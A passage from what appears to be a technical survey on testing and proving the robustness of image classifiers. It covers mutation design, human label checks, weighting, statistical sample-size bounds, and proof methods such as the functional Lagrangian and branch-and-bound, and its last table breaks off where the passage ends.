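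An ordinary generative model does not produce well-controlled mutations. When Yuan and colleagues moved through the latent space of BigGAN, an image generator, an animal's orientation and posture changed together, and neighbouring vectors sometimes produced very different images. They therefore require mutations to be independent and continuous. Independence means that moving along one direction changes only one property. Continuity means that the property changes gradually, so the path from an upright image to one rotated by 30 degrees contains all the rotations in between and nothing else.

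To find independent directions, they compute how fast each pixel changes with each number in the latent vector. They then decompose this matrix into perpendicular directions and discard those that have no real effect on the image. For a collection of high-resolution face photos, this left about 35 directions. To get continuity, they retrain the generator with an added penalty for images along a path that differ from a blend of the images at its two ends. Among thousands of intermediate images sampled for rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, none differed from an end image by more than the two end images differed from each other.

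Independence matters for the weights too, because if a "snow" direction also darkens the photo, some of the weight on snow is really weight on darkness. For weather, GCert avoids this by training a separate generator for each style. Each is trained on two groups of photos, such as sunny and rainy ones, which don't have to show the same scenes.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator that takes the photo itself as an input, together with a latent vector $z$. The set of mutated images is

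$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z \rVert \le r\,\}$$

The networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the centre and spread of the latent vectors for each photo, and $r$ limits the strength of the change. Together they define which images are allowed, but to compute an average, the developer also needs a distribution over $z$ to define how often each image occurs. The normal distribution used to train the generator is a natural candidate, since it gives more weight to changes that were common in the training photos.

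Neither method can produce a condition that was absent from the generator's training data. Yuan and colleagues recommend retraining the generator on photos of the missing condition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but point out that a person can inspect the image from a failed check to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Inspection helps only when a check fails. If the generator draws snow too thinly, the classifier's average goes up and there is no failed image to inspect.

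### Measurement errors

For classifiers that read sensor values, the natural mutations are measurement errors. Scher and Trügler give each input its own distribution of errors. A temperature sensor may be noisier in hot weather than in cold, and an error can't push a percentage above 100.

Scher and Trügler's most realistic case is a network that predicts whether visibility at the airport of Graz, in Austria, is above or below 10 km. Its inputs are ten weather variables from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of 25 km squares. For each hour, ERA5 provides a best estimate and ten alternative versions of the weather. The spread of these versions shows how uncertain each variable is and which errors tend to occur together. Scher and Trügler drew random input errors to match and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, whether it was right or wrong. For many hours the prediction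 almost never changed, and it did not change more than half the time for any hour. A developer could use the same errors to compute an expected predictive probability.

Correlation between errors can affect how often a prediction changes, even if the size of each error stays the same. Suppose a classifier adds two readings and compares the sum with a limit. The sum is 2 units below the limit, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the prediction changes 7.9% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it changes 14.6% of the time, and if the correlation is −0.8, less than 0.1% of the time. Scher and Trügler found that different assumptions about correlation gave different robustness estimates on a small dataset of flower measurements, but hardly changed the estimates on a dataset of radar signals.

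### Testing whether the label survives

Seshia and colleagues express semantic invariance through equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that must all get the same output. For a network that detects cars, a photo in which the car is larger or further to the left belongs to the same group as the original.

In an equivalence class, if photo A is equivalent to photo B, and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C. Small harmless changes don't guarantee this because they can add up to a large one. Dimming a photo by 2% leaves a stop sign readable, but after 200 such steps the photo has less than 2% of its original brightness. The developer therefore has to measure each range from the base input and test whether the label still applies at the far end.

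Seshia and colleagues also suggest describing changes in a semantic feature space, which records what is in the scene, and rendering an image from that description. The label is always known because it comes from the description. But a stop sign rendered under thick snow is still labeled "stop" even if no driver could read it, and it may be unfair to expect the classifier to do better than a driver.

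To measure what people can recognise, Hu and colleagues first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. Their measure of visual change is zero if a change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is one minus the image's score for Visual Information Fidelity, an existing measure of how much of the original's visual information remains.

For each of the eight changes, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet photos. Five people labeled each image, which gave 80,000 answers from about 2,000 participants on Amazon's crowdwork platform. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant had to choose "car" or "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same photo. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly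 below accuracy on the originals. They repeated the experiment for four of the changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

| Change | Tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | not tested |
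| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

People tolerated much less frost and compression on the small images, so a developer can't reuse a limit from one collection of images for another. Hu and colleagues also compared their limits with the ranges in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Its brightness range went beyond what people tolerate, while its ranges for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost ended below people's limits. A developer who uses these ranges unchanged may therefore include some photos that people can't recognise and leave out others that they can.

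The limits are a good starting point but an imperfect test of label preservation. They describe average accuracy, so a particular photo within the limit may still be unreadable. Because the method tests for a significant drop in accuracy, a small experiment can miss a real drop, which would make the limit too generous. Telling cars from other things is also easier than telling a 50 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign. On the other hand, 200 milliseconds is less time than a driver usually has.

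Hu and colleagues then checked 13 image classifiers within these limits. They required accuracy on the changed images to be no lower than on the originals, and no classifier met this requirement with 95% confidence, partly because the measured accuracies were uncertain. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. With that much uncertainty, even a classifier with no measured drop would have failed.

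If nobody checks the labels, some of the "errors" a test finds will be reasonable answers. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines counterexamples from a leading verification program, which searches for small pixel changes that alter a classifier's answer. In one, the program had changed a handwritten 0 until it also resembled a 6, and the classifier answered "6".

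To find such cases automatically, Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group agreed on. For one digit classifier, they excused 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) this way. They then checked the counterexamples by hand, rejecting 13 of the 48 and excusing 44 others, for a total of 79, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts). The automatic method had therefore found only 35 of the 79 excusable answers, and on CIFAR-10 it found 8 of 35, so other classifiers are evidently a poor substitute for people in this task.

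People should label all 20 stop-sign photos before the classifier does, without seeing the originals, and with "can't tell" as one of the answers. If they review only the classifier's failures, every correction improves the score. For example, a reviewer who decides that the snow photo is unreadable raises the average from 0.943 to 0.99. That decision may be right, but the 19 successes may also include unreadable photos that the classifier got right by luck or by relying on the background.

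Checking that people can still recognise a mutated photo takes many participants. If five people all recognise it, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least about 55% of people would. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% would, the developer needs 59 people in a row to recognise it. Testing each mutation at its greatest strength on many base photos and pooling the answers needs fewer people per photo, but this again gives an average over photos.

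### Assigning the weights

Doubling the weight of the failing snow mutation to 0.10 was enough to make the stop-sign classifier fail. To find the weight at which the verdict changes, let the snow mutation have weight $w$ and the other 19 share the rest. The average is then

$$0.99(1 - w) + 0.05w = 0.99 - 0.94w$$

This equals 0.90 when $w$ is about 0.096, so the same classifier passes in any city where snow like this affects fewer than 9.6% of photos and fails where it affects more.

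The developer can estimate such a weight from photos taken in use. Suppose 80 of 1,000 randomly chosen photos from the van show a sign under snow. The estimated weight is then 8%, and the classifier passes with an average of 0.915. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%, and at 9.7% the classifier fails with an average of 0.899. Reporting only the estimate hides that the verdict is uncertain. The photos also have to come from the whole year, since a sample taken only in July would give snow a weight of zero.

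Equal weights are common when no data is available. Hu and colleagues drew the strength of each change uniformly and list this as a limit of their study, because heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Uniform weights are still an assumption, and the choice of weights can change whether a classifier passes. Suppose a classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 for rotations up to 13 degrees and 0.05 for rotations from 13 to 15. If all angles up to 15 degrees are equally likely, the average is 0.865 and the classifier fails. If the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 15 degrees, as it might for a camera that is usually mounted straight, the average is 0.973 and it passes.

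It is clearer to let the weights represent frequency and set a separate floor for each dangerous condition than to give those conditions extra weight. With extra weight, the average no longer describes the classifier's performance in use, and a limit on missed signs derived from it would not hold.

### Combinations of changes

Real photos rarely differ from the original in only one way. A camera needs a longer exposure in low light, so dark photos are also more likely to be blurred. A classifier may handle darkness or blur alone but fail when they occur together, and testing one change at a time would not reveal this.

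| Condition | Share of photos | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Dark only | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Blurred only | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Dark and blurred | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In this invented case the average is 0.878, which is below the floor. If the developer leaves out the last row and rescales the other weights, the average is 0.98. Giving the combination the wrong weight can also change the verdict. Counting photos that are both, 35% are dark and 30% are blurred. A developer who assumes the two are independent will multiply these shares and give the combination a weight of 0.105 instead of 0.15. The average is then 0.907, and the classifier passes.

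Twenty mutations can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even before choosing their strengths. In *TestifAI* (2026, from the software engineering conference ICSE), Arif, Hartung and colleagues investigated whether the results of tests with single changes and pairs can predict the results of the other tests. With three changes, each at strength 0 to 5, there are 216 possible tests: one with no change, 15 with a single change, 75 with a pair and 125 with all three. For each test, they measured the share of inputs that the classifier labelled correctly.

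If changes acted independently, a classifier's accuracy under several changes at once would be the product of its accuracies under each one. In an example from the paper, a classifier that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes would be right on 50.4% when they occur together. Because changes may interact, Arif and colleagues instead trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs. They tested its predictions on five tasks by also running all the combinations. One task was recognizing 43 types of German traffic sign under darkening, video-coding errors, blur and overexposure.

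More than 90% of the predictions for the 216 tests were within 0.1 of the measured share. That figure overstates the method's accuracy on unseen combinations, because about 90 of the tests were in the forest's training data. A harder check is the region where all three changes have a strength of at least 3, which contains only unseen combinations. The error in the average share there reached 0.109 on the worst task, although the overall error in the paper's summary is below 7%. Errors were larger and more variable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other tasks. The method cut the number of classifier runs by 58%, and by up to 83% when it also stopped each test once the result had settled.

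An error of 0.1 is more than twice the running example's margin of 0.043 above its floor. Predictions like these can help a developer choose which combinations to test, but they can't establish that a classifier passes when the margin is this small. Arif and colleagues recommend running some triples if there is reason to suspect an interaction that pairs do not reveal. They also found that training on single changes and pairs gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

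The order of the mutations also matters, since blurring a noisy photo smooths out the noise, but noise added after blurring stays. If every order counts as a separate test, the 216 tests become 916. For a camera, the developer can avoid most of these by following the physical sequence of weather, lens, sensor and compression.

Each combination needs its own check that the label still applies, because changes that are harmless separately can make a sign unreadable together. Arif and colleagues tried an automatic score, Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much a group of images differs from ordinary ones. The score was informative for driving scenes, where two combinations with the same total strength scored about 0.04 and 0.09, and they judged the first likely to be valid and the second likely not. On CIFAR-10, however, some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than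 images with better ones. The score can help people decide which combinations to check first.

### Reviewing and freezing the list

Before freezing the list, a reviewer should look for near-duplicates, because when all mutations have equal weights, each near-duplicate adds weight to the condition it represents. If the developer adds 20 slight variations in brightness, and the classifier gives "stop" 0.99 on all of them, the stop-sign average rises from 0.943 to 0.967 even though the classifier has not changed. Adding two extra versions of the snow mutation instead would lower the average to 0.862. To prevent this, the developer can first assign a weight to each condition and then divide it among the mutations that represent that condition.

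A range that ends just where the classifier begins to fail is another warning sign. In the rotation example, cutting the range from 15 degrees to 13 would raise the average to 0.99. Every limit should therefore be based on something other than the classifier's performance, such as the tolerance of the camera mount or an experiment with people. The reviewer should also look at the strongest version of each mutation, because it is the most likely to change the label.

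Omitted conditions are harder to spot because they don't affect the result. One way to find them is to take a random sample of photos from actual use and count those that no mutation resembles. Suppose 5% of real photos have strong glare, which is missing from the mutation set, and the classifier gives "stop" an average probability of only 0.05 on them. If the other 95% behave like the mutation set, the average in use is 0.95 × 0.943 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.898, which is below the specification's floor even though the classifier passed with 0.943.

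The frozen version should contain everything needed to reproduce the mutated inputs and the average: the code and library versions, the parameter values, the random seeds, the order of combined changes, the weights and their sources, and the results of the label checks. If someone later finds an unreadable photo or a missing condition, the developer should issue a new version and run the classifier on both versions, so that a better score from an easier list isn't mistaken for an improvement in the classifier.

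## Checking whether a classifier meets the requirement

Once the mutation list is fixed, the developer can run the classifier on the mutated inputs and compare its average predicted probability with the required minimum. The developer can compute this average exactly for a short list, but a large or continuous set usually requires sampling, which leaves some uncertainty. A mathematical proof removes this uncertainty, but current proof methods either handle only a few inputs or give very conservative bounds.

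### Running every mutation

If the list of mutations is short, the developer can run the classifier on every mutated input and compute the weighted average directly. For the stop sign, this takes 20 runs and gives 0.943. The answer has no statistical error, provided the classifier runs exactly as it will in use, with the same image resizing, numerical precision and temperature scaling.

An unfinished run already bounds the final average, because every probability lies between zero and one. If the mutations tested so far have a total weight of $W$ and have contributed $S$ to the sum, the final average lies between $S$ and $S + 1 - W$. After 19 photos at 0.99, $S$ is 0.9405, so the classifier passes whatever happens on the twentieth. A developer who only wants the verdict could stop there, but would miss the classifier's only failure if the twentieth photo is the snowy one.

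Combining changes eventually makes the list of inputs too long to check. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) measured this with networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. All the inputs are discrete, so a computer can run the network on every combination. One input has two values, four inputs have 38,000 combinations, and eight have 2.4 billion. Running every combination was faster than the paper's proof method for up to three inputs and slower beyond that.

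A continuous mutation such as rotation has infinitely many possible values, so they can't all be tested. Testing every tenth of a degree gives no guarantee about the angles in between, and a regular grid can miss failures that occur at regular intervals. Randomly chosen angles can miss failures too, but probability theory can bound how far the classifier's average predicted probability over those angles is likely to be from the true average.

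### How many samples to draw

Suppose the developer draws $n$ mutations independently, according to their weights. Let $P_i$ be the probability of the correct label on the $i$th mutated input, $\bar{P}$ the mean of these values, and $\mu$ the true expected predictive probability. By chance, $\bar{P}$ could be well above the floor even though $\mu$ is below it.

Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. For any positive number $s$, the event $\bar{P} - \mu \ge t$ is the same as the event $e^{sn(\bar{P} - \mu)} \ge e^{snt}$. The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of the exponential is a product of $n$ factors, and each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when the $P_i$ lie between zero and one. Therefore

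$$\Pr\big[\bar{P} - \mu \ge t\big] \le e^{n(s^2/8 - st)}$$

The right side is smallest when $s = 4t$, which gives $e^{-2nt^2}$. To keep the risk to at most $\alpha$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.0. If the sample mean exceeds the floor by 0.043, as in the running example, about 810 samples are enough. A margin of 0.01 requires about 15,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples required. That number does not depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the number of mutations.

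This calculation is slightly optimistic for planning. If $\mu$ is exactly 0.943, the sample mean will fall below 0.943 about half the time, and 810 samples will then be too few to support a pass. To have at least a 95% chance of passing such a classifier, the developer needs to allow for a sample mean below $\mu$ as well as one above it. This halves $t$ to 0.0215 and raises $n$ to about 3,240.

The developer can declare a pass if $\bar{P} - t$ is at or above the floor and a failure if $\bar{P} + t$ is below it. Otherwise, the sample mean is too close to the floor to decide, and the developer can draw a larger sample or report that the check was inconclusive.

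For a Bayesian neural network, each sample can combine a new random mutation with a new random network. The mean of these outputs directly estimates the average over both mutations and networks, so 810 pairs are enough wherever 810 runs of a single fixed network would be.

### Using the spread of the probabilities

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread, in which half the probabilities are zero and half are one. A classifier whose average probability is above a high floor can't have that spread. If values between zero and one have mean $\mu$, their variance is at most $\mu(1 - \mu)$, which is 0.09 at a mean of 0.90 and 0.0099 at 0.99, compared with 0.25 in the worst case.

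Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of a small variance. Since the developer doesn't know the true variance, the practical version uses the sample variance $V$ and includes a penalty for estimating it. A standard form states that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

$$\mu \ge \bar{P} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

The table compares the two inequalities at 95% confidence, assuming the sample has the same mean and variance as the full mutation set. The second row has the same spread as the running example but a higher floor of 0.933.

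| Classifier | Margin above the floor | Samples, Hoeffding | Samples, variance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on 95% of mutations, 0.05 on 5% | 0.043 | about 810 | about 490 |
| The same classifier, higher floor | 0.010 | about 15,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.92 on every mutation | 0.020 | about 3,700 | about 430 |

The variance-based inequality helps most when the classifier's predicted probabilities vary little or the margin is small. When the probabilities vary a lot and the margin is wide, the penalty can cancel the benefit. The developer should choose the inequality before seeing the results, because picking the more favourable one afterwards gives the classifier two chances to pass.

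Sampling the difficult mutations more often can reduce the spread further. Suppose snow has a weight of 0.05, but the developer draws it half the time. The developer then multiplies each snowy photo's shortfall from certainty by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each other photo's by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. This changes the shortfall from 0.95 to 0.095 for snowy photos and from 0.01 to 0.019 for the others. The average is still 0.057, but the variance falls by a factor of 29. However, a single weighted shortfall could now be as large as 1.9, and the inequality has to allow for this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on the safety of control systems, extends the variance-based inequality to weighted samples.

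### Testing in stages

Checking the average every hundred samples and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate above 5%, because each extra check is another chance for a classifier that doesn't meet the requirement to pass by luck. One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide $\alpha$ among them. With checks at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 samples, each gets 0.0125, and Hoeffding's inequality requires margins of 0.094, 0.066, 0.047 and 0.033. If the floor is 0.90, a classifier with a sample mean of 0.999 passes at the first check, while one whose mean stays at 0.943 passes only at the last.

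Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built the tool PROVERO on this principle in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. PROVERO tests whether the share of inputs with some yes-or-no property, such as a wrong label, is below a threshold, within a chosen tolerance. With a threshold of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence, the obvious approach of estimating the share to within that tolerance would take over 55 million samples by their formula. For one large network, that is more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor.

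PROVERO first tests whether the share is far below the threshold, then whether it is far above, because these tests need few samples. If neither test gives an answer, it halves the gap on each side and tries again. It needs the full precision only when the share is very close to the threshold. If the true share in the example is 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to return "no". It calculates the maximum number of tests in advance and divides the total error allowance equally among them.

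Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, including five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They changed the inputs with random pixel perturbations of limited size. PROVERO reached a verdict in over 95% of cases on the smaller networks and over 98% on the ImageNet ones. ERAN, a leading proof-based tool at the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation.

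Those savings look larger than they are because the baseline uses more samples than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality would estimate the share to the same precision with a sixth of the samples, so the savings relative to it are about 4.5 to 115 times. PROVERO tests a share rather than a mean probability, but the inequalities it relies on hold for any independent values between zero and one, so the same procedure could compare the average shortfall with $\varepsilon$.

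### Testing many inputs

A check at 95% confidence can wrongly pass a failing input up to 5% of the time. If a developer tests 1,000 base photos and the classifier is slightly below the floor on all of them, about 50 could pass by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, the developer can divide the allowed error rate $\alpha$ by 1,000. Because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, the samples needed per photo rise from about 810 to about 2,680, or about 2.7 million in total.

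Checking the dataset-wide version of the requirement takes far fewer classifier runs. Each sample can use a new random photo and a new random mutation, and about 810 samples are enough for a margin of 0.043. Drawing 81 photos and ten mutations of each also gives 810 runs, but the classifier tends to perform similarly on mutations of the same photo, so the inequality no longer applies to the individual runs.

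For the share-of-inputs version, the developer has to allow for errors within each photo and in the choice of photos. If at least 95% of photos must meet the floor, the developer could use half of $\alpha$ for each source of error and draw 72 random photos. The chance that all 72 meet the floor is below 2.5% if the true share is under 95%. Each photo then needs to pass at a stricter confidence level. With a margin of 0.043, this takes about 2,150 samples per photo, or 155,000 in all.

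### Rare failures

Very rare failures hardly affect whether a classifier's average meets a floor of 0.90. If the classifier is completely wrong on one mutated photo in a million, its average falls by at most a millionth. Rare failures matter when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, or when the developer also wants to know how often the classifier mislabels a sign.

Plain sampling is a poor way to measure small failure probabilities. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability of about $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10% needs $10^{r+2}$ samples. A failure probability of one in a million therefore needs 100 million samples.

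*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a measure of how close the classifier is to failing on each input, such as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The classifier fails when this difference reaches zero.

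The method draws a set of random inputs and finds the level that, say, the worst 10% of them exceed. It discards the rest, copies the worst 10% to restore the original number, and moves each copy by small random steps that never take it below the level. It repeats this with the new set until the level reaches zero. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of inputs that exceeded the level at each stage. A failure probability of one in a million takes six stages with a share of 0.1 each.

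With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps per input at each stage, this takes about 600,000 runs. If the steps make the inputs nearly independent, the typical error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. The method also produces example failures that a developer can inspect or use for training.

If the classifier never fails, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the running estimate, which can only decrease, falls below a chosen minimum. A reported zero doesn't prove that there are no failures, because the moving inputs may have missed a small, separate region of them. Baluta and colleagues object that the method lacks the kind of confidence guarantee PROVERO provides. Later papers that cite the method include *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) and Li and colleagues'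 paper presenting the cumulative robustness curve.

### Analytic estimates for small noise

For small random noise, a formula can replace most of the sampling. Suppose there are two labels, and the score for "stop" leads the other label's score by 3 on the original photo. If the classifier is nearly linear around this photo, normally distributed noise on the pixels produces a normally distributed lead. The standard deviation of the lead is the noise level $\sigma$ multiplied by the length of the gradient, which measures how quickly the lead responds to pixel changes. With a gradient of length 10 and $\sigma$ = 0.1, the lead has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the lead stays positive, which keeps the label at "stop", is 0.9987.

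Han and colleagues extend this calculation to many labels. Noise can make several wrong labels outscore the correct one at once, and adding up the separate probabilities would count such cases more than once, so they use the joint normal distribution of all the leads instead. Their first estimator uses the scores and gradients at the original image. The second averages them over a few noisy copies, so it stays accurate for somewhat larger noise.

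They timed the estimators on 50 small images with an 18-layer network. On a graphics processor, sampling 10,000 noisy copies of each image took 19 minutes and 56 seconds. The first estimator took 2 seconds, and the second, with five copies per image, took 6 seconds.

These formulas give the share of noisy inputs that keep their label, but a mutation-based specification needs the mean probability. For noise that averages zero and affects each pixel independently, a second-order approximation is

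$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x + e)\big] \approx p(y \mid x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 p(y \mid x)}{\partial x_j^2}$$

Here $e$ is the noise and the sum runs over the pixels. The gradient term drops out because upward and downward changes cancel, so the expected change depends on how the probability curves. When the correct label is already very likely, the curve usually bends downwards, so noise lowers the average probability.

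In the two-label example, the probability of "stop" is 0.953 without noise. At $\sigma$ = 0.1, the true average is 0.931 and the approximation gives 0.932. The label stays the same for 99.87% of noisy inputs, so a classifier can keep nearly every label and still fail a floor of 0.95 on the average probability. At $\sigma$ = 0.3, the true average is 0.806 and the approximation gives 0.769. At $\sigma$ = 0.7, the approximation gives −0.05, which is impossible for a probability.

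The estimators of Han and colleagues also become less accurate as the noise grows or the classifier becomes more curved. The limits on their error increase with both, and in experiments the estimators worked over a wider range of noise for networks with smoother outputs. The estimators are therefore useful for screening many photos for sensor noise, but a developer should confirm results near the bound by sampling. They don't apply to snow or large rotations, which move the input far from the original.

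### Proving a limit on an expected softmax

A proof has to cover every input the distribution allows, including those never sampled. Berrada and colleagues developed a method called the functional Lagrangian that does this for their general form of specification. It finds a number guaranteed to be at least as large as the expected softmax probability of an unwanted label. If this number is below the ceiling, the classifier meets the requirement.

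The central idea already works with a single number. Suppose a photo shows a speed-limit sign, and $X$ is the score of "stop" minus the score of "speed limit", the only other label. Noise makes $X$ vary between −5 and 1, with an average of −3. The probability of "stop" is $\mathrm{s}(X) = 1/(1 + e^{-X})$. If we know only the range, we have to assume the worst value, 0.731 at $X = 1$. To use the average as well, we can subtract a multiple of $X$ and add it back:

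$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{s}(X)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{s}(X) - aX] + a\,\mathbb{E}[X] \le \max_{-5 \le x \le 1}\big(\mathrm{s}(x) - ax\big) + a\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

This holds for any $a$. With $a$ = 0.1207, the maximum is 0.610 and the last term is −0.362, so the average probability of "stop" is at most 0.248. This bound proves a ceiling of 0.25, which the worst-case value could not prove.

In a real network, the average of the final scores is unknown because it depends on the layers before them. The functional Lagrangian applies the same step at every layer. Let $X_0$ be the input, $X_k$ the values after layer $k$, and $c(X_K)$ the probability of the unwanted label minus its ceiling. For any functions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$,

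$$\mathbb{E}[c(X_K)] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(X_1)] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1}) - \lambda_k(X_k)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(X_K) - \lambda_K(X_K)\big]$$

because all the added functions cancel. Each term on the right involves at most two neighbouring layers, so the algorithm can find its largest possible value separately. It proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the range of the input, compute a range for every neuron.
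2. Choose a simple form for the functions, such as linear ones.
3. Find the largest value of each term within these ranges.
4. Add these values to get an upper limit for $\mathbb{E}[c(X_K)]$.
5. Adjust the functions by gradient descent to make the limit as low as possible.
6. Recompute the limit exactly, or replace it with a safe overestimate, and check whether it is zero or less.

The earlier steps can use approximate maxima because any choice of functions gives a valid limit, but step 6 can't. Perfect functions would give the exact answer, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For a floor, the steps are the same, with $c$ equal to the floor minus the probability of the correct label.

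The softmax requires a lot of computation because the exact calculation for the last term takes time proportional to $3^d$ for $d$ labels. With ten labels there are 59,049 cases, which a cluster of processors can handle in milliseconds. With the 43 types of German traffic sign there would be more than $10^{20}$ cases, so that classifier would need a looser limit that is faster to compute.

Berrada and colleagues first tested how well networks recognise unfamiliar images, which should get low probabilities for every label. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The certified AUC is a proven lower limit on this figure when an attacker can slightly change the unfamiliar images. For a network with 11.8 million neurons and random dropout, trained on the small CIFAR-10 images,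 the earlier method proved 0% and the functional Lagrangian proved 29%. This is real progress in proof technique, but 29% is still worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Attacks lowered the AUC only to 67%, so the true value under attack lies between 29% and 67%.

For a Bayesian network with one layer of 512 neurons, the share of handwritten digit images with a provably correct answer rose from 60.2% to 74.6%. The proof took 522 seconds on top of the 16 seconds for the earlier method.

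In both experiments, the expected value averages over the network's own randomness, with the input at its worst value within a small distance. Only the third experiment averages over random changes to the input, as a mutation-based specification does. It used an ordinary network with 9,972 neurons and independent noise of at most 0.04 per pixel. The certified AUC rose from 5% to 23%, and the calculation took about 16 minutes. The proof covers any such noise that averages zero, because noise that averages zero and stays within 0.04 also meets the proof's other condition, a limit on the tails of the distribution.

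The method requires every quantity to have a limited range, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the normal distributions in their Bayesian networks at three standard deviations. The quality of the result depends heavily on the ranges from step 1. Independent pixel noise doesn't describe a rotation or a snowfall, which change many pixels together.

### Splitting the input space

Branch-and-bound methods are easier to adapt to such mutations because they can work with the mutation's settings instead of the pixels. They divide the range of settings into boxes and compute limits on the classifier's output in each box. If the limits are too loose to show whether the classifier meets the requirement, they split a box and compute limits for the smaller boxes.

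The earlier classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 for rotations up to 13 degrees and 0.05 for rotations from 13 to 15 degrees. All angles are equally likely. Suppose the proof tool can find the following limits.

| Range of angles | Weight | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11.25 degrees | 0.750 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 11.25 to 13.125 degrees | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 13.125 to 15 degrees | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

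Multiplying by the weights and adding gives an average between 0.745 and 0.881. This proves that the classifier does not meet a floor of 0.90, even though the middle box is still unresolved. If the floor were 0.80, the tool would have to split that box further.

Published methods of this kind bound the probability of an event, such as an unsafe output, rather than an average softmax. They add a box's probability to the lower bound if the event certainly happens everywhere in the box, and subtract it from the upper bound if the event certainly happens nowhere in the box. Boetius and colleagues split the boxes with the most probability first, and process many at once. They prove that their algorithm eventually gives the right answer except in borderline cases, such as a result exactly at the threshold.

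They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. On 125 robustness questions, it took an average of 21 seconds. An earlier tool had taken 33 minutes on better hardware, although on different randomly chosen inputs. For a safety question about one of the networks, they proved after 10 seconds that the violation rate was between 0.17% and 2.92%, and after an hour that it was between 1.12% and 1.75%. Another tool had needed almost nine hours to find the exact rate, 1.43%. A sampling tool took 65 seconds to find an upper limit of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence, which is higher than the limit they had proved after 10 seconds.

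In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for better places to split. Their method samples points, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's branches divide the space into boxes that follow the boundary, so that large safe or unsafe regions stay whole. A standard proof tool then checks each box. The random points are used only to choose where to split, so an unlucky sample slows the check but doesn't invalidate the result.

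| Method | Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Gap between the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | Aircraft safety | 5 | 300 | 1 minute | about 0.016 |
| Boetius and colleagues | Aircraft safety | 5 | 300 | 1 hour | 0.002 to 0.006 |
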